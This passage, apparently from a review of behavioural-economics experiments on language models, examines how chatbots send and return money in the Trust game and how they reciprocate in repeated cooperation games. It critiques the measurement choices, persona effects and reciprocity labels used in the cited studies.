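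The subtraction can miss trust, because a very generous player who also trusts the partner completely might send all 10 in both games, leaving a difference of zero. It also removes more than altruism. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a comparison of human and language-model choices, notes that researchers often interpret Dictator giving as a sign of altruism, fairness norms or concern for self-image.

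The control for sending also has to triple the money. In an ordinary Dictator game, giving up a dollar gives the recipient only one dollar, so a generous player has less reason to give. Using that game as the control therefore underestimates generosity and overestimates trust.

Human data support the idea that generosity affects sending more than returning. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reused an earlier experiment in which 82 women played the Trust game and also divided 50 units of money with a stranger. Those who gave the stranger less than 5 units sent about 49% of their endowment in the Trust game, and those who gave at least 15 sent about 66%. As trustees, the two groups returned almost the same share of their points, 18% and 20%. This pattern is what we would expect from the costs of the two kinds of giving, but each group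 had only about 25 people, so it needs a larger test.

### Chatbots that choose half

*A Turing Test of Whether AI Chatbots Are Behaviorally Similar to Humans* (Mei et al., 2024) tested versions of ChatGPT on a set of economic games and compared their answers with a large human dataset. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu et al., 2024) gave the same games to chatbots from five companies and collected 50 valid answers per model for each game. Its flagship models dated from mid-2024 and are now old.

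As trustors with $100, most models usually sent $50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $53.20 and Gemini 1.5 Pro $51.20. Many people in the dataset sent all $100, and Xie and colleagues describe the models as conservative by comparison. The models' answers also varied much less than the human ones.

Most of the chatbots also gave $50 in an ordinary Dictator game. A model that always splits money in half will give $50 in both games whatever it expects from the other player, so the near-zero difference between the two amounts is probably better evidence of that rule than of how much the model trusts. Varying the multiplier would help separate the two explanations. If each dollar sent became ten dollars instead of three, a trustor who considered the potential return should send more, while a model that follows the rule would still send half.

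Xie and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to the partner's payoff, averaging over all the games. The chatbots came closest to weighting both players equally, and people were slightly more selfish. But equal weighting doesn't describe what the chatbots did as trustors. A trustor who weights both payoffs equally maximizes their total, which is 100 + 2s when the trustor sends s dollars, and so should send all $100. Sending $50 gives up $100 of the possible total. A preference estimated over several games can therefore fit well on average but mispredict behavior in the Trust game.

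As trustees, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100 after the trustor's $50 had grown to $150. The paper calls this returning the investment and half the profit. If the trustee had no other money, though, the trustor, who had kept $50, finishes with $150 and the trustee with $50, whereas returning $50 would have left them with $100 each. The $100 return looks fair if we divide the profit and unusually generous if we compare the final amounts, so calling it "fairness" assumes a standard that isn't specified in the prompt.

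### How much of GPT-4's trust came from its instructions

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) gave each model 53 personas with details such as a name and gender. It reported that the models' choices, especially GPT-4's, were aligned with human ones, and proposed using such agents to simulate people. GPT-4's median transfer was 70% of the endowment, well above the human average of about half.

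Ou and colleagues tested chatbots without detailed personas. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they typed the Trust game into the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini). Both players started with 12 points, and the trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. The researchers ran the game without a persona and then asked each model to play as a selfish or an unselfish person. The human row below gives the results for all 82 women.

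| Player | Sent | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| People | about half | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4, no persona | about half | 32% |
| ChatGPT-4, selfish | 23% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-4, unselfish | 73% | 50% |
| Claude, no persona | about half | 23% |
| Claude, selfish | 20% | 0% |
| Claude, unselfish | 87% | 38% |
| Bard, no persona | about half | 27% |
| Bard, selfish | 49% | 17% |
| Bard, unselfish | 66% | 37% |

GPT-4 sent 70% across 53 detailed personas, which is close to what ChatGPT-4 sent here as an unselfish player and well above what it sent with no persona. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the amounts on offer, so the personas may not fully explain why the 70% is higher than the no-persona result. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 70% as GPT-4's default level of trust.

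Changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect on the amounts sent and returned as changing the model did. Switching between a single game and a repeated one had a smaller effect on sending and almost none on returning. When comparing models, a small difference in instructions could therefore outweigh the difference between two companies' products. But since the personas told the models to be selfish or unselfish, the result mostly shows that the models followed instructions.

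The models followed their personas only up to a point. In a single game, the equilibrium for selfish players is to send nothing, but the "selfish" trustors sent between 20% and 49%. The clearest case is Claude, which returned nothing as a selfish trustee but still sent 20% as a selfish trustor to a partner with the same persona. A selfish player who understood the partner's position would have kept those points.

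The return rates in the table aren't comparable with the 37% in the human meta-analysis, because Ou and colleagues calculated them as a share of everything the trustee held, including the trustee's own 12 points. If the trustor sends 8 points, the trustee receives 24 and holds 36, so the trustor breaks even when the trustee returns 8 of 36, or 22%. The trustor would get back about 6 points at the human rate of 17%, and between 11 and 12 at ChatGPT-4's rate of 32%. In the single game, all three models returned a larger share than these women did, and ChatGPT-4 returned by far the largest.

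That ranking changed in a six-round version. In the first round, people returned 34%, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, and Claude and Bard returned between 17% and 21%. People appeared to recognise that a longer relationship made generosity more worthwhile. Claude sent more than in the single game but didn't return more, and Bard didn't increase either amount.

The models also adapted very little to their partners. Among humans, when the trustee returned 10 percentage points more, the trustor sent about 14 points more in the next round. In the same situation, with no persona, ChatGPT-4 sent 0.3 points more, Bard sent 0.5 less and Claude sent 2.3 less. A variant that ended at random produced different small effects, so Ou and colleagues regard the occasional signs of adaptation as random.

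However, the way the researchers collected these answers has a serious problem. For the single game, each request had a model play both roles in 30 games. The 600 to 700 games for each model and persona therefore came from only about 20 requests, and games within a request were not independent. Writing both players' moves is also closer to inventing a story than to playing with an unknown partner. This could explain part of the weak adaptation and the small variation in the models' answers. Results from separate agents, each seeing only what its own role allows, would be much more convincing.

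### Simulated populations

Researchers have also used the Trust game to test simulations of whole societies. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, built personas from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. Language models played both roles, and trustors started with $10. With both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano, trustors with more education or a higher social class sent more. The average amount sent varied by model.

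Gemini's trustees returned more when they received more, and trustors made a profit at most levels of sending. Sending money was therefore profitable on average in that simulated population, as it is in the human data.

Guan and colleagues also found that the gap between younger and older trustors became clearer as they added agents. This is expected if the model consistently treats younger and older personas differently, because adding agents reduces random error. It doesn't show that the gap exists among people, since adding agents would also make the estimate of a mistaken stereotype more precise. Only a comparison with real trustors of the same ages could show whether people have the same gap.

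### Differences between newer models

*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* reported a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models of the time. The clearest later example is GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. In Affonso's 2026 study of 25 models, it had the lowest trust index, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, 0.66.

| Developer | Number of models | Average trust index |
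|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 0.59 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.50 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0.45 |
| Google | 6 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.41 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.40 |

The full range exaggerates the differences between most of the developers. If OpenAI's average gives each model equal weight, its seven models other than GPT-5 Nano average about 0.45, close to Google's and Alibaba's averages. Anthropic's average is still noticeably higher.

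Affonso writes that trust follows the same pattern as cooperation, and GPT-5 Nano was last on both measures. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, however, cooperated in only 20% of moves in the cooperation games but had a higher trust index than the average for Anthropic's models. One possible reason it sent money more readily than it cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma is that the sender gives up little relative to what the partner gains, as the earlier calculation with w shows. A preference for middling numbers could also produce an index near one half.

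It is unclear what the index measures. The paper defines it only as a normalised measure of trusting behavior. It lists the share sent and the share returned as separate measures, and its trust category also includes a *gift exchange* game, in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how hard to work. An index of 0.50 may therefore not mean that a model sent half of its money, so comparing it directly with the human average of 50% is risky. The public data should make it possible to calculate the share sent in the ordinary Trust game alone.

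If GPT-5 Nano sent almost nothing on average, there would be several possible explanations. It may expect trustees to keep everything, recognise that sending nothing is the equilibrium and follow it, or ignore evidence about its partner. Some of Affonso's scripted trustees return a fixed proportion of what they receive. If that proportion is a half, a trustor who sends 10 finishes with 15 instead of 10, so sending nothing for ten rounds is a serious mistake, but it is correct against a scripted trustee that keeps everything. The index averages over both cases, as the risk-taking index in Chicken does.

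### Building trust between models

A deployed agent may have talked with its partner before sending it money. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to create trust before asking a model to invest. Some trustors had three rounds of friendly small talk with another copy of the same model. Others received a prewritten friendly conversation, or a system prompt that described the partner as, for example, a trusted confidant. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025.

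The researchers used 12 investment prompts, each with a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. The table shows how trusting the models' answers were without any trust-building, on a scale where 100% is the most trusting.

| Model | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.3% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Buyl and colleagues conclude that the models were somewhat less willing to trust when more money was at stake, but the evidence is strong only for Gemini. Each percentage is an average of 12 answers, so one answer changing from investing everything to investing nothing lowers it by 8.3 points, which is as much as GPT-4o's entire drop. DeepSeek invested less at $1,000 but returned to its original level at $100,000.

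Trust-building increased investment mainly for Gemini. It made little difference to GPT-4o, and with the larger budgets it made DeepSeek invest less. Gemini may have had the most room to improve, since the other two models were already investing most of the money. Telling a model only that it was talking to another language model worked less well than describing a specific relationship. The effects on investment also didn't match the effects on the models' stated trust in their partner.

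These prompts measure something broader than trust, because only two of the twelve resemble the Trust game. In those two, the partner can give back up to two or five times the amount received. The other ten include a question about whether the model would like to give the partner some money, with no mention of a return, as well as an ordinary Dictator game, a Prisoner's Dilemma and three loans at 10% interest. A model that tends to give money away will score as trusting on several of the prompts, a confusion that Cox's controls remove. Comparing the two Trust game prompts with the request for a gift would be a rough version of his test.

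Small talk is weak evidence that a partner will return money. If it makes a model invest more, the model may have become friendlier towards the partner without becoming more confident of a return. A record of what the partner did with money in the past should affect that confidence more clearly.

*Social Priors*, an October 2026 paper on how descriptions of AI users affect language models, used records of the partner's behavior in an adaptation of the $10 game from the study with 53 personas. It compared an original model with two sets of further-trained versions, one prosocial and one antisocial. Without a record, both sets sent more than the original, even though the antisocial versions had scored lower on a trust questionnaire.

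After a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the prosocial versions sent about $8.60. The antisocial versions sent $7.30 to a partner described as a person but only $3.70 to one described as a user of an AI assistant. After a record of three exchanges in which the partner had exploited others' trust, both sets of models sent nothing. So these models took the partner's past behavior into account, which the chatbots of 2023 had mostly failed to do in their own repeated games. The difference could come from the newer models or the clearer records.

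When the record of exploitation covered ten exchanges instead of three, the antisocial versions still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent more, $4.30. The increase probably doesn't reflect a more favourable estimate of the partner, because ten betrayals are at least as good a reason for distrust as three. The prosocial versions may have been willing to give money without expecting repayment, or the longer record may have affected them in some way unrelated to its content.

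The paper's Dictator game gives some support to generosity as an explanation. On average, the prosocial versions gave more than the antisocial ones to a user of an AI assistant, who could not give anything back. But the antisocial results varied considerably between *seeds* (repeated training runs with different random starting points), so it is uncertain how much the versions differ in generosity and how much of the difference in sending trust could explain.

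## Repeated play: telling reciprocity from self-interest and imitation

Repeated games show how a model responds to its partner's earlier moves. A model that cooperates after its partner cooperates and defects after its partner defects may be returning favours and punishing slights. However, a selfish player often has good reason to play the same way, and a model that merely continues a pattern in its prompt might also do so.

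### Conditional cooperation rates

The two conditional cooperation rates, here called the after-cooperation rate and the after-defection rate, summarise these responses. In the invented match below, C means cooperation and D means defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C | C | D |
| **Model** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | D | C |

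The partner cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9. The model cooperated in five of the six rounds that came right after these (2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10), so its after-cooperation rate is 83%. The partner also defected in rounds 3, 5 and 6, and the model cooperated in one of the next rounds (4, 6 and 7), so its after-defection rate is 33%. The partner's defection in round 10 doesn't count because the model had no later move.

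The model cooperated 70% of the time overall. A model that ignored its partner and cooperated at random could have the same overall rate, but both of its conditional rates would be close to 70%.

These rates depend only on the partner's move in the previous round, so they can fail to show that a model is still retaliating for an earlier defection. Suppose the partner defects in round 1 and cooperates in the other nine, while the model cooperates in round 1 and then defects in every later round. The model's after-cooperation rate is 0 out of 8 and its after-defection rate is 0 out of 1. A model that defects in all ten rounds would have the same two rates.

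### What copying means in each game

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so its rates are 100% and 0%. Whether such rates are evidence of reciprocity depends on the game.

A selfish player can produce the same cooperation rates as tit-for-tat without any gratitude or resentment. Suppose it cares only about the current round and thinks its partner is 80% likely to repeat its last move. In a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 2/3, it should hunt stag after the partner hunts stag, and hare after the partner hunts hare. If it thinks the partner is only 60% likely to repeat its move, it should hunt hare in both cases.

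In Chicken, the same reasoning leads to the opposite behavior. With the OVGU payoffs, insisting is the better choice for a selfish player only if the partner is more than 90% likely to yield. A selfish player who is 95% sure that the partner will repeat its last move should therefore insist after the partner yields and yield after the partner insists. That gives an after-cooperation rate of 0% and an after-defection rate of 100%. Copying the partner's last move is the best selfish reply only if the partner will probably switch. This happens when two players take turns, since each makes the move the other made last. Tit-for-tat rates in Chicken could therefore come from successful turn-taking.

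In a single anonymous Trust game, the trustee has no partner's move to predict, and repaying is simply a loss.

| Game | Selfish reply after cooperation | Selfish reply after defection | Copying the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | hunt stag | hunt hare | is the selfish best reply |
| Chicken | insist | yield | is costly in the current round |
| Trust game (trustee) | keep everything | nothing to decide if the trustor sent nothing | repaying always costs money |
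| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect | defect | is costly after cooperation |

The table assumes that the partner will probably repeat its move and that the player ignores later rounds. The Trust game is the only one of the three games in which repayment goes against self-interest, and even there reciprocity is only one possible motive.

### Testing for reputation and imitation

Once the Trust game has several rounds, a selfish trustee may repay so that the trustor keeps sending money. Suppose the trustor sends $5 each round and the trustee receives $15. The trustee can return $5 and keep $10, or keep everything, in which case the trustor never sends money again. If the chance of another round is always δ, repaying every time earns the trustee an expected total of $10 / (1 − δ), compared with $15 for keeping everything once. Repaying is the better selfish policy whenever δ is above one third.

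A known last round removes the motive to cooperate for future gain. A trustee who repaid only to receive more money later should keep everything in the final round, and a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma should defect. The test doesn't work in the Stag Hunt, where even selfish players should hunt stag in the last round if they expect their partner to. It works only partly in Chicken, where a player who had been yielding to encourage turn-taking loses that reason but should still yield if the partner seems unlikely to.

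**Random partners** can mean a new partner each round or a partner whose moves are random. In the first design, each new partner knows nothing about the model's past, so the model has no reputation to protect. A selfish model may still copy the last partner's move in the Stag Hunt, because that move is some evidence of what the next partner will do. The researcher can remove this motive too by telling the model that a coin flip decides the partner's moves. With a threshold of 2/3, a selfish player should then always hunt hare, because the chance that the partner hunts stag is only 1/2. A model that keeps copying the coin is probably imitating, since the last flip doesn't predict the next one and involves no kindness to reciprocate.

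**Shuffled histories** test for imitation more directly. Language models are good at continuing patterns, including a record in which "you" repeatedly copied the other player. The researcher can shuffle the model's own earlier moves in such a record and correct the points to match, leaving the partner's moves and the whole last round unchanged. A model that was continuing the pattern should then copy less often, while a model that reciprocates still has the same recent act to respond to. The test is imperfect because shuffling may make a partner's defection look like a justified response to one of the model's own.

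*The Memory Curse* (2026) instead compares the same model with a short and a long record of play, and argues that longer recall reduces cooperation. This comparison measures the effect of a longer history but can't identify its cause, because a longer record contains both more past betrayals and more text to imitate.

### GPT-4's unforgiving cooperation

Akata and colleagues had five models play 144 different games with two players and two actions. The models played each other and themselves in 1,224 matches of ten rounds each. Each model's score was the number of points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its interest.

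GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.99 in "win–win" games, where one outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in games related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 0.80 in "biased" games, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The win–win category would include a Stag Hunt, but it would also include games in which the best choice is obvious, so the 0.99 is weak evidence about trust in a partner.

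The researchers then examined a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 8, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 5. Against a scripted partner that defected only in the first of ten rounds, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. This is the permanent grudge from the earlier example, and conditional rates alone would not have revealed it.

Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving, which fits, and selfish, which is less convincing. Against a script that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and scored 80 points. It could have scored 82 by defecting only in the last round, or 100 by defecting throughout. Claude 2 defected in nine rounds against the same script and scored 98.

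The published scores also only partly support the claim that GPT-4 played this game better than the other agents. It averaged about 73 points across the eight opponents, compared with 79 for Claude 2 and 80 for a script that always defected. GPT-4 did score above the average of all the other players.

GPT-4 passed the last-round test by cooperating in round ten, but it may have ignored how long the game would last. In further experiments, it didn't adjust its play in the final round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, describes language models that cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to the chance of another round, a major influence on human cooperation.

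When the researchers told GPT-4 that its partner might make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. When they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. Knowing that the partner wouldn't retaliate may have removed its reason to cooperate, which would suggest that some of its earlier cooperation was strategic. But GPT-4 may instead have defected because it expected the partner to defect.

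### Noticing a pattern without acting on it

GPT-4 had more trouble with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. If both choose the first player's preferred option, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. These payoffs are reversed if both choose the other option, and neither player gets anything if their choices differ. Like Chicken, the game has two equilibria, each favoring a different player, and alternating between them is a fair way to share the points.

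Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. It earned 50 points but would have earned 85 by following the script's pattern, so even a purely self-interested player should have alternated.

GPT-4 had detected the pattern, though. When asked to predict the other player's moves, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, and from round 3 when it was an outside observer of the same match. If a model responds little to a partner's behavior, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the behavior.

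GPT-4 largely overcame the problem when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call *social chain-of-thought* prompting. It then alternated from round 5, and the share of matching rounds rose from 50% to 80%. In the original set-up, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so it couldn't write down a prediction first. Newer models that write out their reasoning may make this prediction without a special prompt. Predicting the partner's move might also have helped the chatbots that Ou and colleagues tested, which barely adapted to their partners in the repeated Trust game.

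The researchers then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step improved coordination and raised people's scores by about 0.7 points a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation without clearly changing people's scores. People also more often mistook the version with the prediction step for a human.

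### Reciprocity and the last round in newer models

Affonso calculated both conditional rates for 25 newer models and, for some of them, published cooperation rates for every round. The table below shows a selection, in percentages.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
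| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

These figures, like the study's overall cooperation rates, come from its ten cooperation games, which don't include the Stag Hunt, Chicken or the Trust game. In these games, cooperating after others have cooperated usually earns a player less in the current round than defecting would, so a high rate of it is more interesting than it would be in the Stag Hunt. But in the El Farol bar game, one of the ten, players want to visit a bar only if few others do, so the selfish best reply is to do the opposite of the others, as in Chicken. Pooling the games therefore mixes different incentives. *CoopEval* (2026) is more useful because it plots conditional moves separately for each game, including a Trust game.

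Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of its 72 matches in round 10, the last round, almost as often as in round 9. Its partners were scripts, some of which had stopped cooperating by then. If Opus responded to its partners' previous moves at its usual rates, about 59% of the scripts had cooperated in round 9, and Opus was probably cooperating with nearly all of those and almost none of the others. The 56.9% therefore partly reflects the choice of scripts and is not directly comparable with the last-round rate for people, which Affonso says is typically 10% to 20%.

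The mix of partners can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero, because the model cooperated in 54% of the same matches one round earlier. A selfish player facing tit-for-tat should also cooperate until the last round and then defect. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), doing so over ten rounds earns 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating and 14 for always defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is therefore good evidence that much of its earlier cooperation depended on the prospect of future rounds.

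The last round also lowers the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro cooperates after its partner has cooperated. If its partners cooperated in round 9 about as often as in other rounds, leaving out round 10 would raise this rate from 77.5% to about 87%. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 may therefore have responded similarly to cooperation before the last round.

Affonso suggests that some Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may not be reasoning backwards from the last round. Continuing a tit-for-tat pattern would also produce last-round cooperation, and an assigned personality can too. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents with cooperative personas cooperated fully in the final round of all four games tested. Pairs with at least one selfish persona generally cooperated less in that round than in a one-round game.

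### Problems with the reciprocity labels

Affonso also sorts the models into types. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A "grudge-holder" also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. Affonso labels GPT-4.1 (72.2% and 1.5%) a strict reciprocator, although it fits the definition of a grudge-holder, and labels Gemini 3 Pro (77.5% and 2.8%) a grudge-holder.

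A bigger problem is that the definition would count perfect tit-for-tat as a grudge-holder, because it never cooperates immediately after a defection, even though it cooperates again right after the partner does. A model holds a grudge when it keeps defecting after the partner has returned to cooperation, as GPT-4 did with the script that defected once. Measuring this requires a separate rate for rounds in which the partner has just cooperated but had defected earlier.

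Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected. Affonso calls this "anti-reciprocal" and says that it matches no equilibrium strategy. In Chicken, a selfish player who expects the partner to repeat its last move should also cooperate more after defection, though this would be hard to justify in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama's pattern may not hold across experiments, since *The Memory Curse* lists the same model among its consistent cooperators.

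### Training an agent to influence its partner

In the experiments so far, the models' parameters stayed fixed and only the history in the prompt changed. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studied agents that keep learning. Reinforcement learning adjusted their parameters to make high-scoring choices more likely. All the agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google.

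An ordinary learner updated its parameters after every 20-round match, treating its partner as a fixed part of the environment. A "shaper" updated only after five matches in a row, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. Its score over the five matches therefore included how its own moves affected what the partner learned. Training an agent this way is called *opponent shaping*.

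The Chicken payoffs were R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = −5. When two ordinary learners trained together, one ended up yielding and the other insisting, with the roles varying between runs. When a shaper trained with an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 2.98 points a round and the learner 1.01. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its yielding. The learner adapted by yielding, and afterwards did so in almost every round. Judged by cooperation rate alone, the learner would look extremely cooperative, even though it was being exploited.

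The researchers checked whether the shaper's extra information explained its success. They gave one of two ordinary learners a count of earlier outcomes in the current match, and it reached its preferred equilibrium in 80% of runs. When they changed the letters labelling the partner's options, the same kind of learner reached the worse equilibrium every time. The new letters had changed how often the partner yielded at the start, and training then reinforced that difference. A shaper still got its preferred result with the new letters, so the extra information alone doesn't explain its advantage.

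In the Stag Hunt, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, two ordinary learners ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. Training the shaper only to increase its own points led to exploitation in Chicken but to mutual benefit in the Stag Hunt.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and the agents could communicate only through their moves. The results are most relevant to agents that train on data from their own interactions. An agent with fixed parameters can respond to the history in its prompt, but this experiment doesn't show how easily a partner could manipulate it through that history.

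### Repaying strangers when word gets around

Reputation can also make it worthwhile to help someone who can never return the favour. In *indirect reciprocity*, people help those who have helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a donation game in which no two agents met more than once. A donor could give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. In the next round, the donor became a recipient.

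In the gossip version, each recipient told the whole group how the donor had behaved, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. If future donors help only agents with a good reputation, an agent that donates gives up c points now and gains b in the next round. A selfish agent should donate if γb is at least c, where γ is how much it values a point in the next round relative to a point now. The experiments set γ to 0.99 by default. If agents know which round is last, reasoning backwards from it removes this incentive, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

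The prompts told the agents to pursue their own long-term interest. The table shows how often they donated when the game had no announced end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
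| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased donations in every model, but some of the averages are imprecise. Each average comes from five runs, and the standard error for Qwen was 24 percentage points. The reported reputation scores imply that each agent made only four donation decisions, so the agents were responding more to a description of an endless game than to long experience of one.

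When the game had a known end, the models Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models mostly refused to donate, even with gossip, while some chat models still donated often. The researchers conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely and that chat models cooperate too much. The table gives only limited support for this contrast. Without gossip, two of the four chat models never donated either, and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved almost the same in both modes. The unprofitable donations all came from GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

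The content of the gossip mattered too. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1 without explaining which was good, cooperation fell sharply. They also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still earned more than these two agents, apparently because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

Gossip also raised the agents' earnings in an investment scenario resembling the Trust game, where one agent invests and another, the trustee, decides how much to return. In this scenario, even a selfish trustee has a reason to repay a stranger, because the stranger can warn future investors. The original Trust game ruled out this motive by keeping players anonymous. An agent that trades on a platform with public reviews does have this motive, so its repayments there are weak evidence of how it would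 treat a partner who could never report it.

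## How instructions, stories and the partner's identity change the choices

A selfish agent should respond to public reviews because they change what it stands to gain. But models also respond to changes that don't affect the possible gains, such as renaming the currency.

### Telling a model to maximise its points

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. The prompt stated that the model's objective was to maximise its total points. Eight models defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, by far the oldest, split its choices between cooperating and defecting.

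Two of the eight, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also took part in Affonso's study, where they cooperated far more often.

| | Kundu and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash cooperates | almost never | 56.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates | almost never | 39.8% |
| Goal in the prompt | maximise total points | none mentioned in the published description |
| Length | one round | usually ten rounds, end announced |
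| Games | one Prisoner's Dilemma | ten cooperation games |
| Partner | an unspecified player | other models, copies and scripts |
| Answer | a probability for each action | one action per round |

Repetition alone, rather than the goal sentence, could explain much of the gap. A selfish player facing tit-for-tat for ten rounds does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. Affonso reports that Gemini 3 Flash does roughly this, with moderate cooperation until a sharp drop at the end. The last round is also most like a one-round game. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.1% after a defection, so its average depends heavily on whom it played.

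The choice of game also affects how to interpret a cooperation rate. In Affonso's "harsh" Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each (R), while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 (T) and the cooperator gets 0 (S). Players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points, more than the 3 they get by always cooperating. A 50% cooperation rate could therefore be the best joint result in that game, whereas in his standard version, where T is 5, it leaves the players with fewer points than always cooperating.

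Neither study ran the four versions of one game needed to measure the effect of the goal sentence: one round and ten rounds, each with and without the sentence.

### A partner who decides alike

Kundu and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when a model learns that its partner resembles it. They added a sentence to the prompt stating that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 70% similar to the model's own. They defined similarity in the prompt as how alike the two were in reasoning about the same strategic problem, and added that both agents were still maximising their own points and that both had this information. They tested scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten answers per model at each step.

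Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether cooperating here is a mistake. Under *causal decision theory*, a player should consider only what a choice causes. Since a move can't affect a simultaneous move by someone else, the player should defect even against an exact copy. Under *evidential decision theory*, the player should also consider what the choice indicates, and choosing to cooperate is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. According to Kundu and colleagues, more capable models expressed attitudes more favourable to the evidential view in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7. If that trend continues, stronger models may respond more to claims that a partner is similar to them.

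If the partner makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. If the partner instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − b, cooperating still earns 2b but defecting earns b + 3(1 − b), and the threshold rises to 75%. The models' written reasoning usually relied on the first assumption and occasionally on the second.

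Changing the payoffs had roughly the effect that the first calculation predicts. Raising R to 5 and T to 6 lowers the threshold to 20%, and raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to 10%. In these versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once the score reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all four payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so did not qualitatively change the choices. These results are much better evidence that the models were using the payoffs than a cooperation rate from a single game would be.

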